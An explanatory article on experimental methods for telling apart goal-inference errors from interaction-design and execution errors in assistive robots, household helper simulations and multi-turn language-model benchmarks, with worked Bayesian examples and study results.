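# Telling wrong goals from bad assistance: how experiments separate inference errors from interaction-design errors

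## Two ways an assistant can fail its user

An assistant that infers what its user wants must estimate the goal from what the user does or says, then turn that estimate into help. Robot arms for people with limited movement, simulated household helpers, calendar software and language-model chatbots can all work this way, and all of them can fail at either step. They may pursue a goal the user does not have, or pursue the right goal in a way that hinders the user. The two failures can look alike to the user, because in both cases the task takes too long or ends badly, but they need different repairs. Fixing a wrong estimate requires more evidence or a better model of the user, while fixing clumsy help requires new rules about when to act, how much control to take, and what to ask or show. Anyone who wants to improve an assistant therefore needs to know which step went wrong, which is hard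 to determine.

### The chain from the user to the cup

A robot arm sits beside a kitchen table, with two cups in reach. The user wants cup A and steers the arm with a joystick. This is slow because the joystick has fewer directions than the arm has joints. The robot helps by guessing which cup the user wants and adding its own movements. Engineers call this shared autonomy, or shared control. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) defines it as control that combines the user's input with the robot's autonomous actions to achieve the user's goals.

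Four steps connect the user to the cup. The first is the user's behaviour, here a push on the joystick. The second is goal inference, in which the robot uses the push to compute a belief, a probability for each cup. The third is the assistance policy, the rule that turns this belief into an action. The fourth is execution, in which motors and a gripper carry out the movement.

The split between belief and policy goes back at least to Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, who divided assistance into predicting what the user wants and deciding how to use the prediction. For the deciding they proposed a general form, arbitration, which sets how much weight the user's command and the robot's command each get:

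movement = (1 − α) × U + α × P

U is the user's command, P is the robot's prediction of what the user wants, and α lies between 0 and 1. Timid assistance keeps α small even when the robot is confident in its prediction, while aggressive assistance makes α large even when the prediction is uncertain. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) still blends commands with this formula, but puts the problem of choosing the goal set (the goals the robot considers possible) ahead of the inference.

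The arm can fail at every step. The user's thumb may slip and push towards B, which gives the robot misleading evidence. Or the user may push correctly and the robot still infers that the goal is B. Both cases result in an inference error, meaning that the assistant acts on a goal that is not the user's. People also choose wrong plans and wrong goals, and *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) describes a goal-inference method that accounts for these mistakes as well as slips.

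Now suppose the robot correctly infers goal A. It can still make interaction-design errors, such as helping at the wrong time, taking too much or too little control, or asking, showing or explaining badly. It may take over the arm while the user is still steering around a vase, wait until the user has done nearly all the work, or set off without showing which cup it is reaching for. According to *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy*, too little autonomy leaves the user with a heavy workload, and too much reduces their sense of control. Standard systems also help silently towards the most likely goal. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes this as a communication gap and tries to close it by making the robot's motion reveal its belief about the goal.

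Software without a body has the same problem. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a late-1990s program that read incoming e-mail, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting, and offered to open the calendar. LookOut could be right about the meeting and still interrupt someone halfway through reading the message. Horvitz therefore recorded how long several users stayed on a message before calling up the service by hand. He found that they waited longer when the message was longer, and he gave LookOut a timing model separate from its estimate of the user's goal.

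An execution error happens at the last link, when the robot reaches for A at a good moment and in a good way but drops it. *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026) criticises methods that base their help on the user's intent alone, because a robot can recognise a task that it cannot reliably perform.

### How a push becomes a probability

Most of the robot studies compute the belief with Bayes' rule. For a goal g and an observed action a,

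P(g | a) = P(a | g) × P(g) / sum over all listed goals g′ of P(a | g′) × P(g′)

P(g) is the prior, the probability of the goal before the action. P(a | g) is the likelihood, the probability that a user with that goal would act this way. The denominator makes the results sum to one. After each action, the new belief becomes the prior for the next, so a series of small pushes can add up to strong evidence. Fu and colleagues use this update, and *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) treats it, together with blending that depends on confidence, as the standard pipeline.

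The likelihood has to come from a model of the user. The usual choice is noisy rationality, also known as the Boltzmann model, in which actions that serve a goal better are exponentially more likely:

P(a | g) ∝ exp(β × value of a for goal g)

In *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016) applied this to a person moving towards one of several targets, with the value rising as the person came closer to the target. The number β measures how diligently the person pursues the goal. At β = 0, every action is equally likely and the robot learns nothing from watching. As β grows, the best action's probability gets close to 1, so a single detour makes a goal much less probable.

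The model is convenient but often wrong about people. One problem is that its probabilities depend on the number of options. If one path leads left and one equally good path leads right, it gives the left path a probability of 0.5. Adding two more equally good paths on the right lowers that to 0.25, although the left path hasn't changed. This example comes from *LESS is More* (2020), which proposes a model that accounts for how similar the options are. A more serious problem is that people depart from the best action in regular ways, while the model treats these departures as random. Dragan and Srinivasa watched some users steer the arm one joint at a time, an orderly strategy that looks roundabout under a model that assumes short paths. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) reports that a model that allows for such habits predicted real human behaviour far more accurately than plain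 noisy rationality. An inference error can therefore come from a wrong model of the user, even when the arithmetic is correct.

### A sound belief that turns out wrong

It can also arise when the model is right. Say the robot has no reason to favour either cup, so each has a prior of 0.5. The user pushes the joystick in a direction that has a likelihood of 0.4 if cup A is wanted and 0.1 if cup B is, four times as much for A. Then

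P(A | push) = (0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.8

The designer has programmed the robot to take over as soon as the probability it assigns to one cup passes 0.75. It assigns 0.8 to A, so it takes over and heads for A. Out of a hundred users who push this way, eighty want A and twenty want B. The robot therefore heads for the wrong cup one time in five, even though 0.8 is the correct probability.

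Under the definitions above, the twenty failures are inference errors, not interaction-design errors, because the robot acted on a goal that was not the user's. Yet a designer could have prevented all twenty takeovers by raising the threshold to 0.85, without changing the inference, though the other eighty users would have had to push a little longer. The definitions classify failures only by what happened, so they don't determine which part of the system is to blame. That depends on what would have happened if one part had been different.

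Horvitz's analysis helps with half of the problem, because it gives a way to tell whether a threshold is a good one. Let b be what the user gains when the assistant acts on a goal the user really has, compared with doing nothing, and let c be what the user loses when the assistant acts on a goal the user does not have. With belief p, acting is worth p × b − (1 − p) × c more than doing nothing. This is zero at the threshold

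p* = c / (b + c)

and above that point the assistant should act. A threshold of 0.75 is therefore correct if a wrong takeover does three times as much harm as a right one does good. In that case a belief of 0.8 justified the takeover, and the twenty wrong cups are the cost of a good policy. If a wrong takeover is five times as bad (the cup is full of hot coffee, perhaps), the threshold should be 5/6, or about 0.83. The robot should have waited, and the same twenty failures now count against the threshold. Horvitz adds that these values shift with the situation, since an unwanted interruption costs more when the user is deep in other work. He also allows for asking. A question usually costs less than a wrong action but is worth less than a right action without one, so the assistant may need two thresholds, one for asking and one for acting, and 0.8 might fall between them.

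How much error a policy can tolerate can partly be measured. In Dragan and Srinivasa's study, with eight users, aggressive help was the more efficient kind overall only if the robot was wrong in less than 16% of cases. By that standard, one in five is too many. But the figure is specific to their tasks and their two arbitration rules, so it cannot be applied to the cups. It also does not isolate inference errors, because they counted the robot as wrong if it had either a wrong goal or a bad motion, such as one that collides with an unseen obstacle.

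The inference could also be at fault. A belief of 0.8 is sound given one push, but a robot that also considered where the arm had started, or which cup the user drank from yesterday, might have given the right cup a probability of 0.95 by the same moment. Whether the inference failed depends on how much evidence we think it should have used.

The links also affect one another in both directions. Dragan and Srinivasa found the user's goal easier to predict under timid help, because people steered less precisely when the robot took over readily. An aggressive policy can thus produce inference errors that a timid one would have avoided. Some newer systems deliberately combine inference and assistance. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) trains the belief and the arbitration together, and task performance shapes both. Others weight the movement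 towards each cup by its probability instead of choosing one, so there is no single guess to call right or wrong.

### When the wanted cup is not on the list

Bayes' rule compares only the goals in the goal set. Suppose the user pushes towards a third cup, C, which the designer left out. The push fits neither A nor B well, with a likelihood of 0.04 if the user wants A and 0.01 if the user wants B. The rule depends only on the ratio of these likelihoods, which is again four to one, so the belief in A is again 0.8. The robot takes over as before, but its choice is certain to be wrong because C is not in the goal set.

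The outcome is an inference error by definition, but a better update over the same list could not have prevented it. A remedy has to add the missing goal or detect that something is missing. Small likelihoods for every listed goal suggest a gap, but this evidence disappears when the robot rescales its beliefs to add up to one. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) uses this evidence as a test: if what the person does is unlikely under every hypothesis, the set of hypotheses is inadequate. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) applies the idea to shared autonomy, where a standard blending method had pulled users towards a listed goal only because it lay near their path. Fu and colleagues go further by having a language model propose new goals as the scene changes. If the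 user's commands still match none of them, the robot hands back full control.

### Why the usual measures cannot locate the fault

Studies of assistants mostly report how often the task succeeded, how long it took and how satisfied the users were. Three robot arms could have the same success rate, each delivering the right cup in 80 of 100 trials, but fail for different reasons. The first reaches for the wrong cup in the other 20. The second always identifies the right cup, but its movements conflict with the user's commands, and in 20 trials the user gives up. The third drops the cup 20 times.

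Completion time has the same weakness, because it increases both when the user must correct a wrong guess and when a right guess arrives late. It can also hide errors altogether if they are corrected quickly. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, a robot that inferred the person's goal held a wrong belief about 27% of the time, yet teams needed only about a third of a second longer per trial than with a robot that knew the goal from the start.

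Satisfaction ratings did not separate inference errors from other faults in a study by Liu and colleagues. Users rated how well the robot understood them, along with its fluency, trustworthiness, capability and contribution. If the ratings could identify inference errors, giving the robot perfect knowledge of the goal should have raised the scores for understanding more than the others. The analysis gave no sign of this (p = 0.97 for a difference between the scales). Users may still be able to tell when a robot has inferred the wrong goal, but these ratings did not reveal it. Some of Dragan and Srinivasa's users did not even notice that the aggressive robot had taken charge, and felt that its motion matched their own very well.

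To locate a fault, researchers need to change one link in the chain while keeping the others fixed, or examine the links directly. In an oracle-goal condition, they tell the assistant the user's true goal and measure how much of the problem disappears. They can also set the assistant's guess to be right or wrong and see how well each way of helping works when the guess is wrong. An interface ablation keeps the goal-inference method and changes how the assistant acts or presents itself. In some studies, researchers vary both the inference and the way of helping, so they can estimate how much each contributes to a shortfall and check for a joint effect, which appears only when both change. Others test the inference alone, often on recorded behaviour, by comparing its guesses with people's actual goals. Failure coding leaves the assistant unchanged. After the sessions, people or programs assign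 each failed session to a category of cause.

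## Telling the helper the true goal: robots and household simulations

Suppose a researcher tells each of the three robot arms which cup the user wants. The arm that reached for the wrong cup in 20 of 100 trials now delivers the right one in all 100. The arm whose movements conflict with the user's commands still succeeds in only 80, as does the arm that drops cups. Giving the assistant the true goal is called the oracle-goal condition. If help stays poor in this condition, inference was not the only fault.

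A real assistant may have several of these faults at once, so researchers compare its scores with and without the true goal. If a robot arm delivers 80 out of 100 cups when it infers the goal and 92 when it is given the true one, perfect inference would let it deliver 12 more, and the other eight failures have another cause. The comparison does not show whether those eight come from clumsy help or a weak grip. It also does not prove that inference errors caused the 12 failures, because a higher threshold for taking over might have prevented some of them. The subtraction works only if nothing but the goal has changed, and researchers often give the oracle version other advantages that raise its score.

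### An oracle robot with human partners

Liu and colleagues tested the condition with people in an online game. The screen showed five or six tasks as circles. The participant clicked on a circle to send a cartoon figure to it, while a robot moved towards a circle of its own choice. Either partner could complete an orange circle alone by reaching it, but a blue one needed both partners there at once. The two could not communicate. If the robot misjudged where the person was going, it might head for the same orange circle or leave the person waiting at a blue one.

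All the robots used the same planner, which computes the fastest way to divide the remaining circles, on the assumption that the person will act optimally from then on. They differed in what they learned about the person's next circle, and when:

- The fixed robot made a plan at the start and changed it only when it no longer worked, for instance because the person had already taken one of its circles.
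- The reactive robot made a new plan each time the person reached a circle.
- The predictive robot made new plans while the person was still on the way.

The predictive robot came in an oracle version, which received the person's goal at the moment of the click, and a Bayesian version, which inferred it from the figure's movement. Liu and colleagues made the figure follow a curve that first veered to one side, because on a straight path the Bayesian robot would nearly always have found the right goal at once.

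This gave a 3 by 2 mixed design, with three levels of adaptivity that every participant experienced and two types of inference that varied between participants. Everyone worked with the fixed and reactive robots. For the predictive robot, half had the oracle version and half had the Bayesian one, so nobody had to tell four robots apart. Liu and colleagues recruited 234 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, excluded 32 who failed attention checks and six because of an experimental error, and analysed the remaining 196. Each person played 45 trials, 15 layouts with each of three robots, and gave ratings on a seven-point scale.

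| Comparison | Time saved per trial | Gain in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive over fixed | 0.52 s | 0.72 |
| Bayesian over reactive, same participants | 0.47 s | 0.91 |
| Oracle over reactive, same participants | 0.69 s | 1.44 |
| Oracle over Bayesian, different participants | 0.34 s | 0.36 |

Inference errors therefore wasted time and reduced goodwill, but they did not change the ranking. In both groups the predictive robot came first, the reactive robot second and the fixed robot last. In this game, guessing early was better than waiting until the person's goal was certain, as the reactive robot did. The Bayesian robot often acted on a wrong belief, 41% of the time on the hardest layout, but was still faster on average. The ranking also held across a set of layouts that Liu and colleagues had chosen so that different layouts would favor different robots.

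The size of the oracle's advantage is less certain than the ranking. Subtracting the two groups' gains over the reactive robot gives 0.69 − 0.47 = 0.22 seconds, not 0.34. The other 0.12 seconds is how much faster the oracle group was with the reactive robot, which was identical for everyone. That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.46). The 0.22-second estimate allows for it, so it is probably the better one. For the ratings, the same subtraction makes the advantage larger, 0.53 points instead of 0.36. People who had worked with the oracle seem to have rated the reactive robot a little lower, perhaps because it looked worse beside a better partner.

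Liu and colleagues expected the oracle robot to complete more of the orange circles than the Bayesian robot, but over the whole experiment the oracle robot completed 1.7 fewer. They suspect that when the Bayesian robot inferred the wrong goal, it sometimes took another orange circle instead. Judging the robots by how much of the work they did would have favored the one that made inference errors.

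The oracle removed the wait for evidence as well as the wrong guesses, because it had the goal from the moment of the click. The Bayesian robot had to watch the figure move first, so it would have started later even if all its guesses had been right. The time difference therefore combines wrong guesses with right guesses that came late. This delay comes from the inference, which needs time to collect evidence, although late help usually counts as an interaction-design error. A third version of the robot could separate the two effects by receiving the true goal only after the delay that the Bayesian robot typically needs.

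The oracle knew the person's next circle but not what they planned to do afterwards, so for later moves it assumed optimal behaviour, as the others did. Liu and colleagues drew the curve, so they also controlled how hard the inference was. Participants could not steer the figure to make their goal clearer or change course when the robot got it wrong. Inference errors would have done less harm with a straighter path and more with a more misleading one.

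### Household helpers with true, inferred and random goals

The game had at most six possible goals at a time. A household has far more, and getting one wrong can do more damage. Puig, Shu and colleagues (2020), in *Watch-And-Help*, built a set of simulated apartments in which a helper called Bob assists a simulated resident called Alice. Bob first watches a single recording of Alice doing a task. He then joins her in a different apartment, where she wants the same result, and has to help her get there in as few steps as possible. A goal is a list of conditions, such as two plates and one wine glass on the dinner table. Success means meeting every condition within 250 steps. The other main measure is

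speedup = (steps Alice needs alone / steps they need together) − 1

so a speedup of 1 means that the task takes half as long.

Puig and colleagues ran the same planner with three kinds of goal: the true one, the one Bob had inferred from the recording, and a random one. With the true goal, the planner helped more than any other helper that had to search the apartment for itself. With the inferred goal, it still helped. With a random goal, it did harm, because Bob competently pursued the wrong goal and kept undoing what Alice had done. The two got in each other's way in 40% of episodes, and in 65% when the task was to put away groceries or set out a meal.

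The oracle, which is given the true goal, shows how much better help could become. The random-goal helper is a useful addition because it shows how much the help depends on the goal. If Bob had done equally well with any goal, there would have been no reason to improve his inference.

But when Bob was given the true goal, he could also see Alice's plan, and he used it to avoid doing the same work or bumping into her. The difference in performance between the inferred and the true goal therefore includes the benefit of knowing what she will do next. That share could be large, because the inference was already good. Of the conditions that Bob attributed to Alice, 85% were really part of her goal, and he found 96% of the conditions in her goal. Puig and colleagues also tested two stronger oracles. In one, Bob knew the true goal and where everything in the apartment was, and in the other, Alice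 had full knowledge of the apartment as well. These comparisons show how much knowing the apartment helps, but no version gave Bob the true goal without Alice's plan.

Another comparison exposed an execution error unrelated to the goal. Two helpers used the same learned policy to choose which condition to work on next. One passed that choice to a planner that worked out the movements, and it helped Alice effectively. The other used a learned policy for the movements too, and did no better than a helper that acted at random. This second helper usually picked up the right object but then failed to put it in the right place.

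A helper's performance on *Watch-And-Help* can be a misleading sign of what it understands, although *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026), a review of the field, praises the benchmark for "verifying understanding through collaboration". The helper that could not put things down chose sensible things to work on but collaborated badly. A Bob who acted at random, understanding nothing, made no significant difference across all the tasks, but he sometimes sped Alice up by opening cupboards, which let her see what was inside.

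In the harder half of the benchmark, Alice's goal combined two activities, such as putting away groceries and washing dishes. Bob inferred these goals much less accurately. Only 68% of the conditions he listed were right, and he found only 64% of the true ones. Alice succeeded in 95.4% of episodes alone and 88.6% with Bob's help, although the work went faster on average with his help, with a speedup of 0.21. Puig and colleagues attribute the worse results on these tasks than on the simpler ones to the poorer inference. That is plausible, but on these tasks they compared the inferring planner only with Alice working alone. Combined activities may also be harder to help with, even for a helper that knows the goal. Their explanation would have been supported if a planner given the true goal had kept the success rate at 95%, and refuted if the rate had still fallen to 88%.

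Twelve people then played Alice in 90 trials, with helpers that had inferred or random goals but none that had the true goal. The ranking of the helpers stayed the same, but the random-goal helper completed more tasks with people than with the simulated Alice. When people noticed that Bob was working against them, they left the disputed objects and finished something else first, while the simulated Alice kept competing for the same objects until time ran out. A simulated partner that cannot adapt this way will make inference errors look more harmful than they are.

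### An oracle with a different planner

In *Watch-And-Help*, Bob inferred the goal once, before he started, and could not revise it. *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) removed the recording, so the helper had to infer the goal while helping. The method, also called NOPA, starts with a neural network that proposes 20 possible goals based on what has changed in the apartment so far. A planner then predicts what the resident would do next under each goal, and the helper discards the goals whose predictions do not match what the resident does.

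The helper then looks for a step that would be useful under many of the remaining goals. It favours steps that are likely to be needed and would save the resident time, and penalises steps that take it a long time or leave the apartment untidy. If the resident clearly wants plates but the helper can't tell which table they are for, it brings the plates to the resident. If it has picked up something that turns out not to be needed, it can put it back.

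For an upper bound, Puig and colleagues gave another helper the true goal. It reached an average speedup of 1.29. At that speedup, a task that takes the resident 100 steps alone takes about 44 with help. This oracle is in one respect a cleaner comparison than the one in *Watch-And-Help*. Every helper in the new challenge could see the whole apartment, so the oracle had no advantage in knowing where things were.

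However, the helper that knew the true goal used the older planner from *Watch-And-Help*. Comparing it with NOPA changes both the goal information and the assistance policy, so the difference between them doesn't isolate the effect of inference errors. A better comparison is with a helper that ran the same older planner on its single most probable guess. 1.29 also may not be the most a helper could achieve. The older planner works directly towards the final goal, while NOPA's can also take useful detours, such as handing an apple to a resident who is already standing next to the fridge. NOPA's planner might have done better if given the true goal, but the experiment did not test that combination.

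The test with people had no oracle either. Ten participants played 40 trials, alone or with one of three helpers: NOPA, the older planner with its best guess, and the older planner with a random goal. The helpers ranked in the same order as with the simulated resident, and NOPA's performance did not differ significantly between people and the simulation (p = 0.40). But with only ten episodes, the test could have missed a moderate difference. The 1.29 was measured with a simulated resident, so it is still unknown how much a person would gain from a helper that knew the goal.

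### When the oracle also gets better eyes

*Constrained Human-AI Cooperation* (Du, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) made the problem harder in two ways. The helper sees only camera images from its own position, and its simulated partner has a physical limitation. The partner may be a child who cannot reach high shelves, a wheelchair user whose way is blocked, someone pushing a bicycle, or someone too frail to lift furniture. In most tasks the partner is collecting objects of one kind, such as fruit, along with one or more extras, and the helper has to work out which objects to bring. The main score is the share of target objects the two deliver before time runs out.

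One helper followed handwritten rules and picked its targets at random from the available objects, without trying to infer the goal. The oracle helper followed the same rules but was given the true goal. Because the policy stays the same, these two helpers are more closely matched than those in the other household studies. But the oracle also knew how far the task had progressed, and it received true object segmentation (the exact outline and identity of everything in view), while the other helper had to rely on a vision model.

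The last two columns below show a score that Du and colleagues call goal inference accuracy. They did not report it for the moving-house task.

| Task | Delivered without helper | Delivered with rule-based helper | Delivered with oracle helper | Inference accuracy, rule-based | Inference accuracy, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limitation | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| Objects placed high | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.91 |
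| Containers placed high | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.91 |
| High goal location | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| Objects placed low | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| Obstacles | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.82 |
| Shopping | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Moving house | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.76 | – | – |

The oracle beat the rule-based helper in every task, by 0.11 to 0.26. The moving-house task suggests that a good part of this lead came from the oracle's better sight and knowledge of progress, rather than from knowing the goal. In that task the partner wants every piece of furniture on the truck, so a helper that picks furniture at random cannot pick the wrong piece. The oracle still led by 0.11, almost as much as the 0.12 in the shopping task, where it did matter which objects the helper chose. The comparison is rough, because the tasks differ and each score comes from only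 12 episodes (the standard error of both moving-house scores is 0.04).

In the shopping task, the partner brings a child who sometimes runs off, and the helper is supposed to follow the child. The child was away from the partner in 30% of frames with the rule-based helper but in only 17% with the oracle. Knowing which groceries the partner wants should not help a helper notice a running child, but seeing every object correctly might, so the oracle's advantage may not come only from knowing the goal. Measuring the effect of the goal alone would require one helper with true labels and task progress but no goal, and another with the goal but ordinary vision.

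Even with its advantages, the oracle left between 18% and 51% of the target objects undelivered. Wrong goals cannot explain these losses, because the oracle was told the true goal. Du and colleagues regard the oracle as close to the best a helper could do. If they are right, the time limit and the difficulty of the tasks would account for most of the losses. But the oracle's rules are handwritten, and nobody has shown that they are the best ones, so some of the loss could be due to bad assistance.

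### An accuracy score that a perfect guesser fails

The goal inference accuracy in the table is the fraction of the helper's delivered objects that were targets. Du and colleagues take it to reflect whether the helper has correctly determined what its partner needs. It must also depend on something other than inference, because the oracle has nothing to infer and still scored between 0.82 and 0.91 instead of 1.

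Du and colleagues do not explain the shortfall. The containers may be the cause. The helper uses them to carry several objects at once, and they disappear on reaching the goal. If the count includes containers, a helper that brings three apples in a basket gets three out of four. Whatever the reason, the measure depends on what the helper carried and put down as well as on what it believed.

The rule-based helper shows the same problem. Its score ranges from 0.15 to 0.44 depending on the task. A helper that picked randomly from a list of valid plans beat it in several tasks, scoring 0.24 against 0.15 when the partner had no limitation. Neither helper infers anything, so these differences cannot reflect better or worse inference.

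A low score can also come from a policy that prevents the helper from learning the goal. Du and colleagues tested a helper that combined GPT-4 with a model for recognising the partner's actions. The recognition model was right 86% of the time on validation clips, but the helper's goal inference accuracy was mostly below 0.5. They attribute this partly to the partner often being too far away or partly hidden, and partly to GPT-4 failing to balance watching the partner against doing the work. The
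second problem is a fault in how the helper acts, but it shows up as an inference error. A similar helper that received camera images directly erred in the opposite direction. When it could not tell what the partner wanted, it kept following them, sometimes blocked their path, and delivered nothing. These runs used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in May and June 2024, so they don't show how well current models would do.

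Good inference did not guarantee good help either. Du and colleagues also adapted a method from *Smart Help* (2024), a study of household robots that adjust to what their users can do. Their version predicted the partner's current activity, such as picking something up, with 93% accuracy, partly because it received the partner's true actions as input. Yet in five of the eight tasks, the helper and partner together delivered less than the partner did alone. Du and colleagues attribute this to the policy, which had very little training and had to learn from images. The result points to the same conclusion, although this is not an oracle-goal condition, because predicting an activity is easier than knowing the whole list of wanted objects.

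The scores in all three household studies also don't capture a failure that matters to users. *Smart Help* describes a helper that correctly infers what the user wants and then takes over, which can make the user uncomfortable. Such a helper would do very well in a simulation that counts steps or delivered objects. An oracle helper could score close to the maximum and still be unwanted, and only ratings from people who had worked with it would reveal that. Of the four studies, only the game by Liu and colleagues let people work with an oracle and rate it.

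## Telling the assistant the true goal: language models

In the robot and household studies, researchers replaced the helper's estimate of the goal with the true goal. A language model usually has no separate estimate to replace, so researchers can only add the true goal to its input, next to everything the user has said before. The model may still act on one of those earlier statements, so the oracle-goal condition does not guarantee that a chatbot pursues the true goal.

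*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) ran this condition on IntentFlux, a benchmark in which users revise their requests mid-conversation.

### A request that changes along the way

IntentFlux starts from existing tasks that a program can grade, such as writing code, solving a school maths problem or querying a database. Zhang and colleagues split each task into separate requirements. A user simulator, a language model that plays the user, reveals these over several messages and changes some of them. It may name one programming language and later replace it with another, or add a condition and later withdraw it. Zhang and colleagues kept a withdrawn condition only if obeying it would change the grade. The final requirements exactly match those of the original task, so the original grader still applies. In the last message, the simulator asks for the answer without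 repeating the requirements.

They gave 125 of these tasks to one model, Qwen3.5-122B, in four ways. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| What the model read | Mean score |
|---|---|
| The final request alone, in one turn | 0.778 |
| The whole conversation | 0.367 |
| The conversation and a tracker's list of current requirements | 0.467 |
| The conversation and the true list of current requirements | 0.549 |

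The tracker is part of StateForge, a system that Zhang and colleagues built around the model. After each user message, a language model updates the list of requirements that still apply and removes any conclusions based on a requirement the user has dropped. The assistant reads this list just before the user's latest message. In the oracle condition, the assistant gets the true list when it writes its final answer.

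The conversation lowered the score by 0.411. Providing the true list recovered 0.182 of that, or 44%, and left a gap of 0.229. Zhang and colleagues do not attribute this gap to interaction alone, because the oracle condition keeps the old dialogue in context and the one-turn condition does not. That dialogue includes the replaced values, the withdrawn conditions and the model's earlier replies, some of which answer a request that no longer holds.

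Some of the 0.229 could therefore still come from inference errors. A model that has the true list but still follows a withdrawn condition is acting on a goal the user no longer has. But models often left deleted items out of their answers, so following old requirements does not explain every failure. In tasks that involved calling a software tool, a common mistake was to put a new value in the wrong slot, like entering a new arrival date as the departure date. That looks more like an execution error, since the model used the new value. Zhang and colleagues did not count these cases, so it is unknown how much of the 0.229 comes from inference errors and how much from execution errors.

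The 0.182 difference probably also reflects two other aids. The oracle condition appears to run inside StateForge, which keeps track of the required output format and can make the model answer again if it breaks that format. The model that read only the conversation had neither aid. A closer comparison, from a separate run, is between StateForge with its own list, which scored 0.428, and StateForge with the true list, which scored 0.551. The gain was 0.123, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.044 to 0.202. Perfect tracking would clearly help, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

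It is also unclear why StateForge helps. In the same run, Zhang and colleagues replaced the tracker with a plain recap of the conversation, using the same amount of computation. Two versions of the recap scored 0.403 and 0.441, and neither differed reliably from StateForge's 0.428. Restating the request may matter more than working out which parts of it still hold. Shortening the conversation was less useful. A system that keeps a rolling summary scored 0.354 and one that compacts the history scored 0.392, against 0.367 for the untouched dialogue. A summary can preserve both the old value and the new one, leaving the model to choose between them.

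### What the length of the conversation explains

The drop appeared in all eight models that Zhang and colleagues tested, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. The models got full marks on 58% to 64% of the tasks in one turn, and on 18% to 26% in the hardest conversations, which had the most replaced and withdrawn requirements. But these conversations were also the longest, and language models can do worse on long inputs even when nothing in them is misleading.

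To check this, Zhang and colleagues built conversations with the same number of turns but no revisions. The user gave the final request in the first message and then kept confirming that nothing had changed. Qwen3.5-122B scored 0.734, close to the 0.778 it reached in one turn, while the matching conversations with revisions scored 0.469. The extra turns therefore lowered the score by 0.044, and the revisions lowered it by another 0.265. The 0.469 is well above the 0.367 in the main comparison, although the model and the tasks were the same. Zhang and colleagues do not explain this difference or state how difficult the matched conversations were, so these may have contained fewer revisions than those in the main comparison.

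The control also helps to interpret the oracle result. The model scored 0.734 with the true request and a long but harmless dialogue, and 0.549 with the true request and a dialogue full of outdated requirements. Most of the 0.229 that the oracle left unrecovered therefore seems to come from the outdated requirements rather than the length. The comparison is loose because the true request came at the start in one case and at the end in the other.

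The 21 maths problems were an exception. The score fell from 0.952 to 0.667 both in the harmless conversations and in the ones with revisions. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the model committing to an answer too early. Without the harmless conversations as a control, these failures would have looked like failures to follow a changing request.

A small detail of the simulated user's script can hide the effect entirely. Zhang and colleagues also tested the model on 100 tasks in a simulated service, such as ordering a delivery or booking travel. It scored 0.697 when it received the final request directly and 0.594 when it had to recover the request from the conversation. In the original version of the test, the simulated user ended by repeating the complete final request, which accidentally turned the ordinary condition into an oracle condition. The model scored 0.720 with that ending,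 so the loss disappeared. A benchmark whose simulated users end with a summary can therefore make an assistant look good at following changes when it has only copied the last message.

In this test, the true request raised the score to 0.764, above the 0.697 for the direct request, so the direct request was not the best the model could do. If the oracle had only removed inference errors, its score should at most have matched that of the direct request. The difference may be chance, or the true list may have been easier to act on than the request it replaced.

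### The same request in pieces

The users in IntentFlux change their minds, but models also fail when users only reveal their request gradually. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split ordinary instructions into pieces and had a user simulator reveal at most one piece per message. In one maths problem, the user first asks how long it will take until Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Without withdrawing anything, the user adds in later messages that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he needs 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes.

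A fair comparison has to rule out the possibility that cutting up the instruction damaged it. Laban and colleagues therefore used three conditions: the original instruction in one message, all the pieces joined in one message as a list, and the pieces revealed gradually. They ran 600 instructions through 15 models, ten times in each condition, for more than 200,000 conversations in total. On average, models kept 95.1% of their original score with the joined list, so the rewording did little harm. With gradual instructions they lost 39%. The scores for GPT-4.1 are typical of the stronger models:

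| Task | Full instruction | Joined list | Revealed gradually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Querying a database | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calling software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| School maths | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Describing a table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summarising documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

The joined list supplies the true request but also removes the conversation. Laban and colleagues also tried a version in which the user repeated all the pieces in a final message at the end of the conversation. This comes close to the oracle condition of Zhang and colleagues, because the model has the complete request while the old dialogue remains. Across four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 with gradual instructions, 76.6 with the final recap and 90.9 with the joined list. The recap recovered 17.5 of the 31.8 points lost, or 55%, leaving the model 14.3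 points short even though it had just read every requirement.

Even the 55% figure is generous. The later conference version, *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026), points out that a conversation gets credit for its best attempt, while a single message allows only one. The recap adds an attempt after all the others have failed, so it could never lower the score, and some of the gain may come from the extra attempt.

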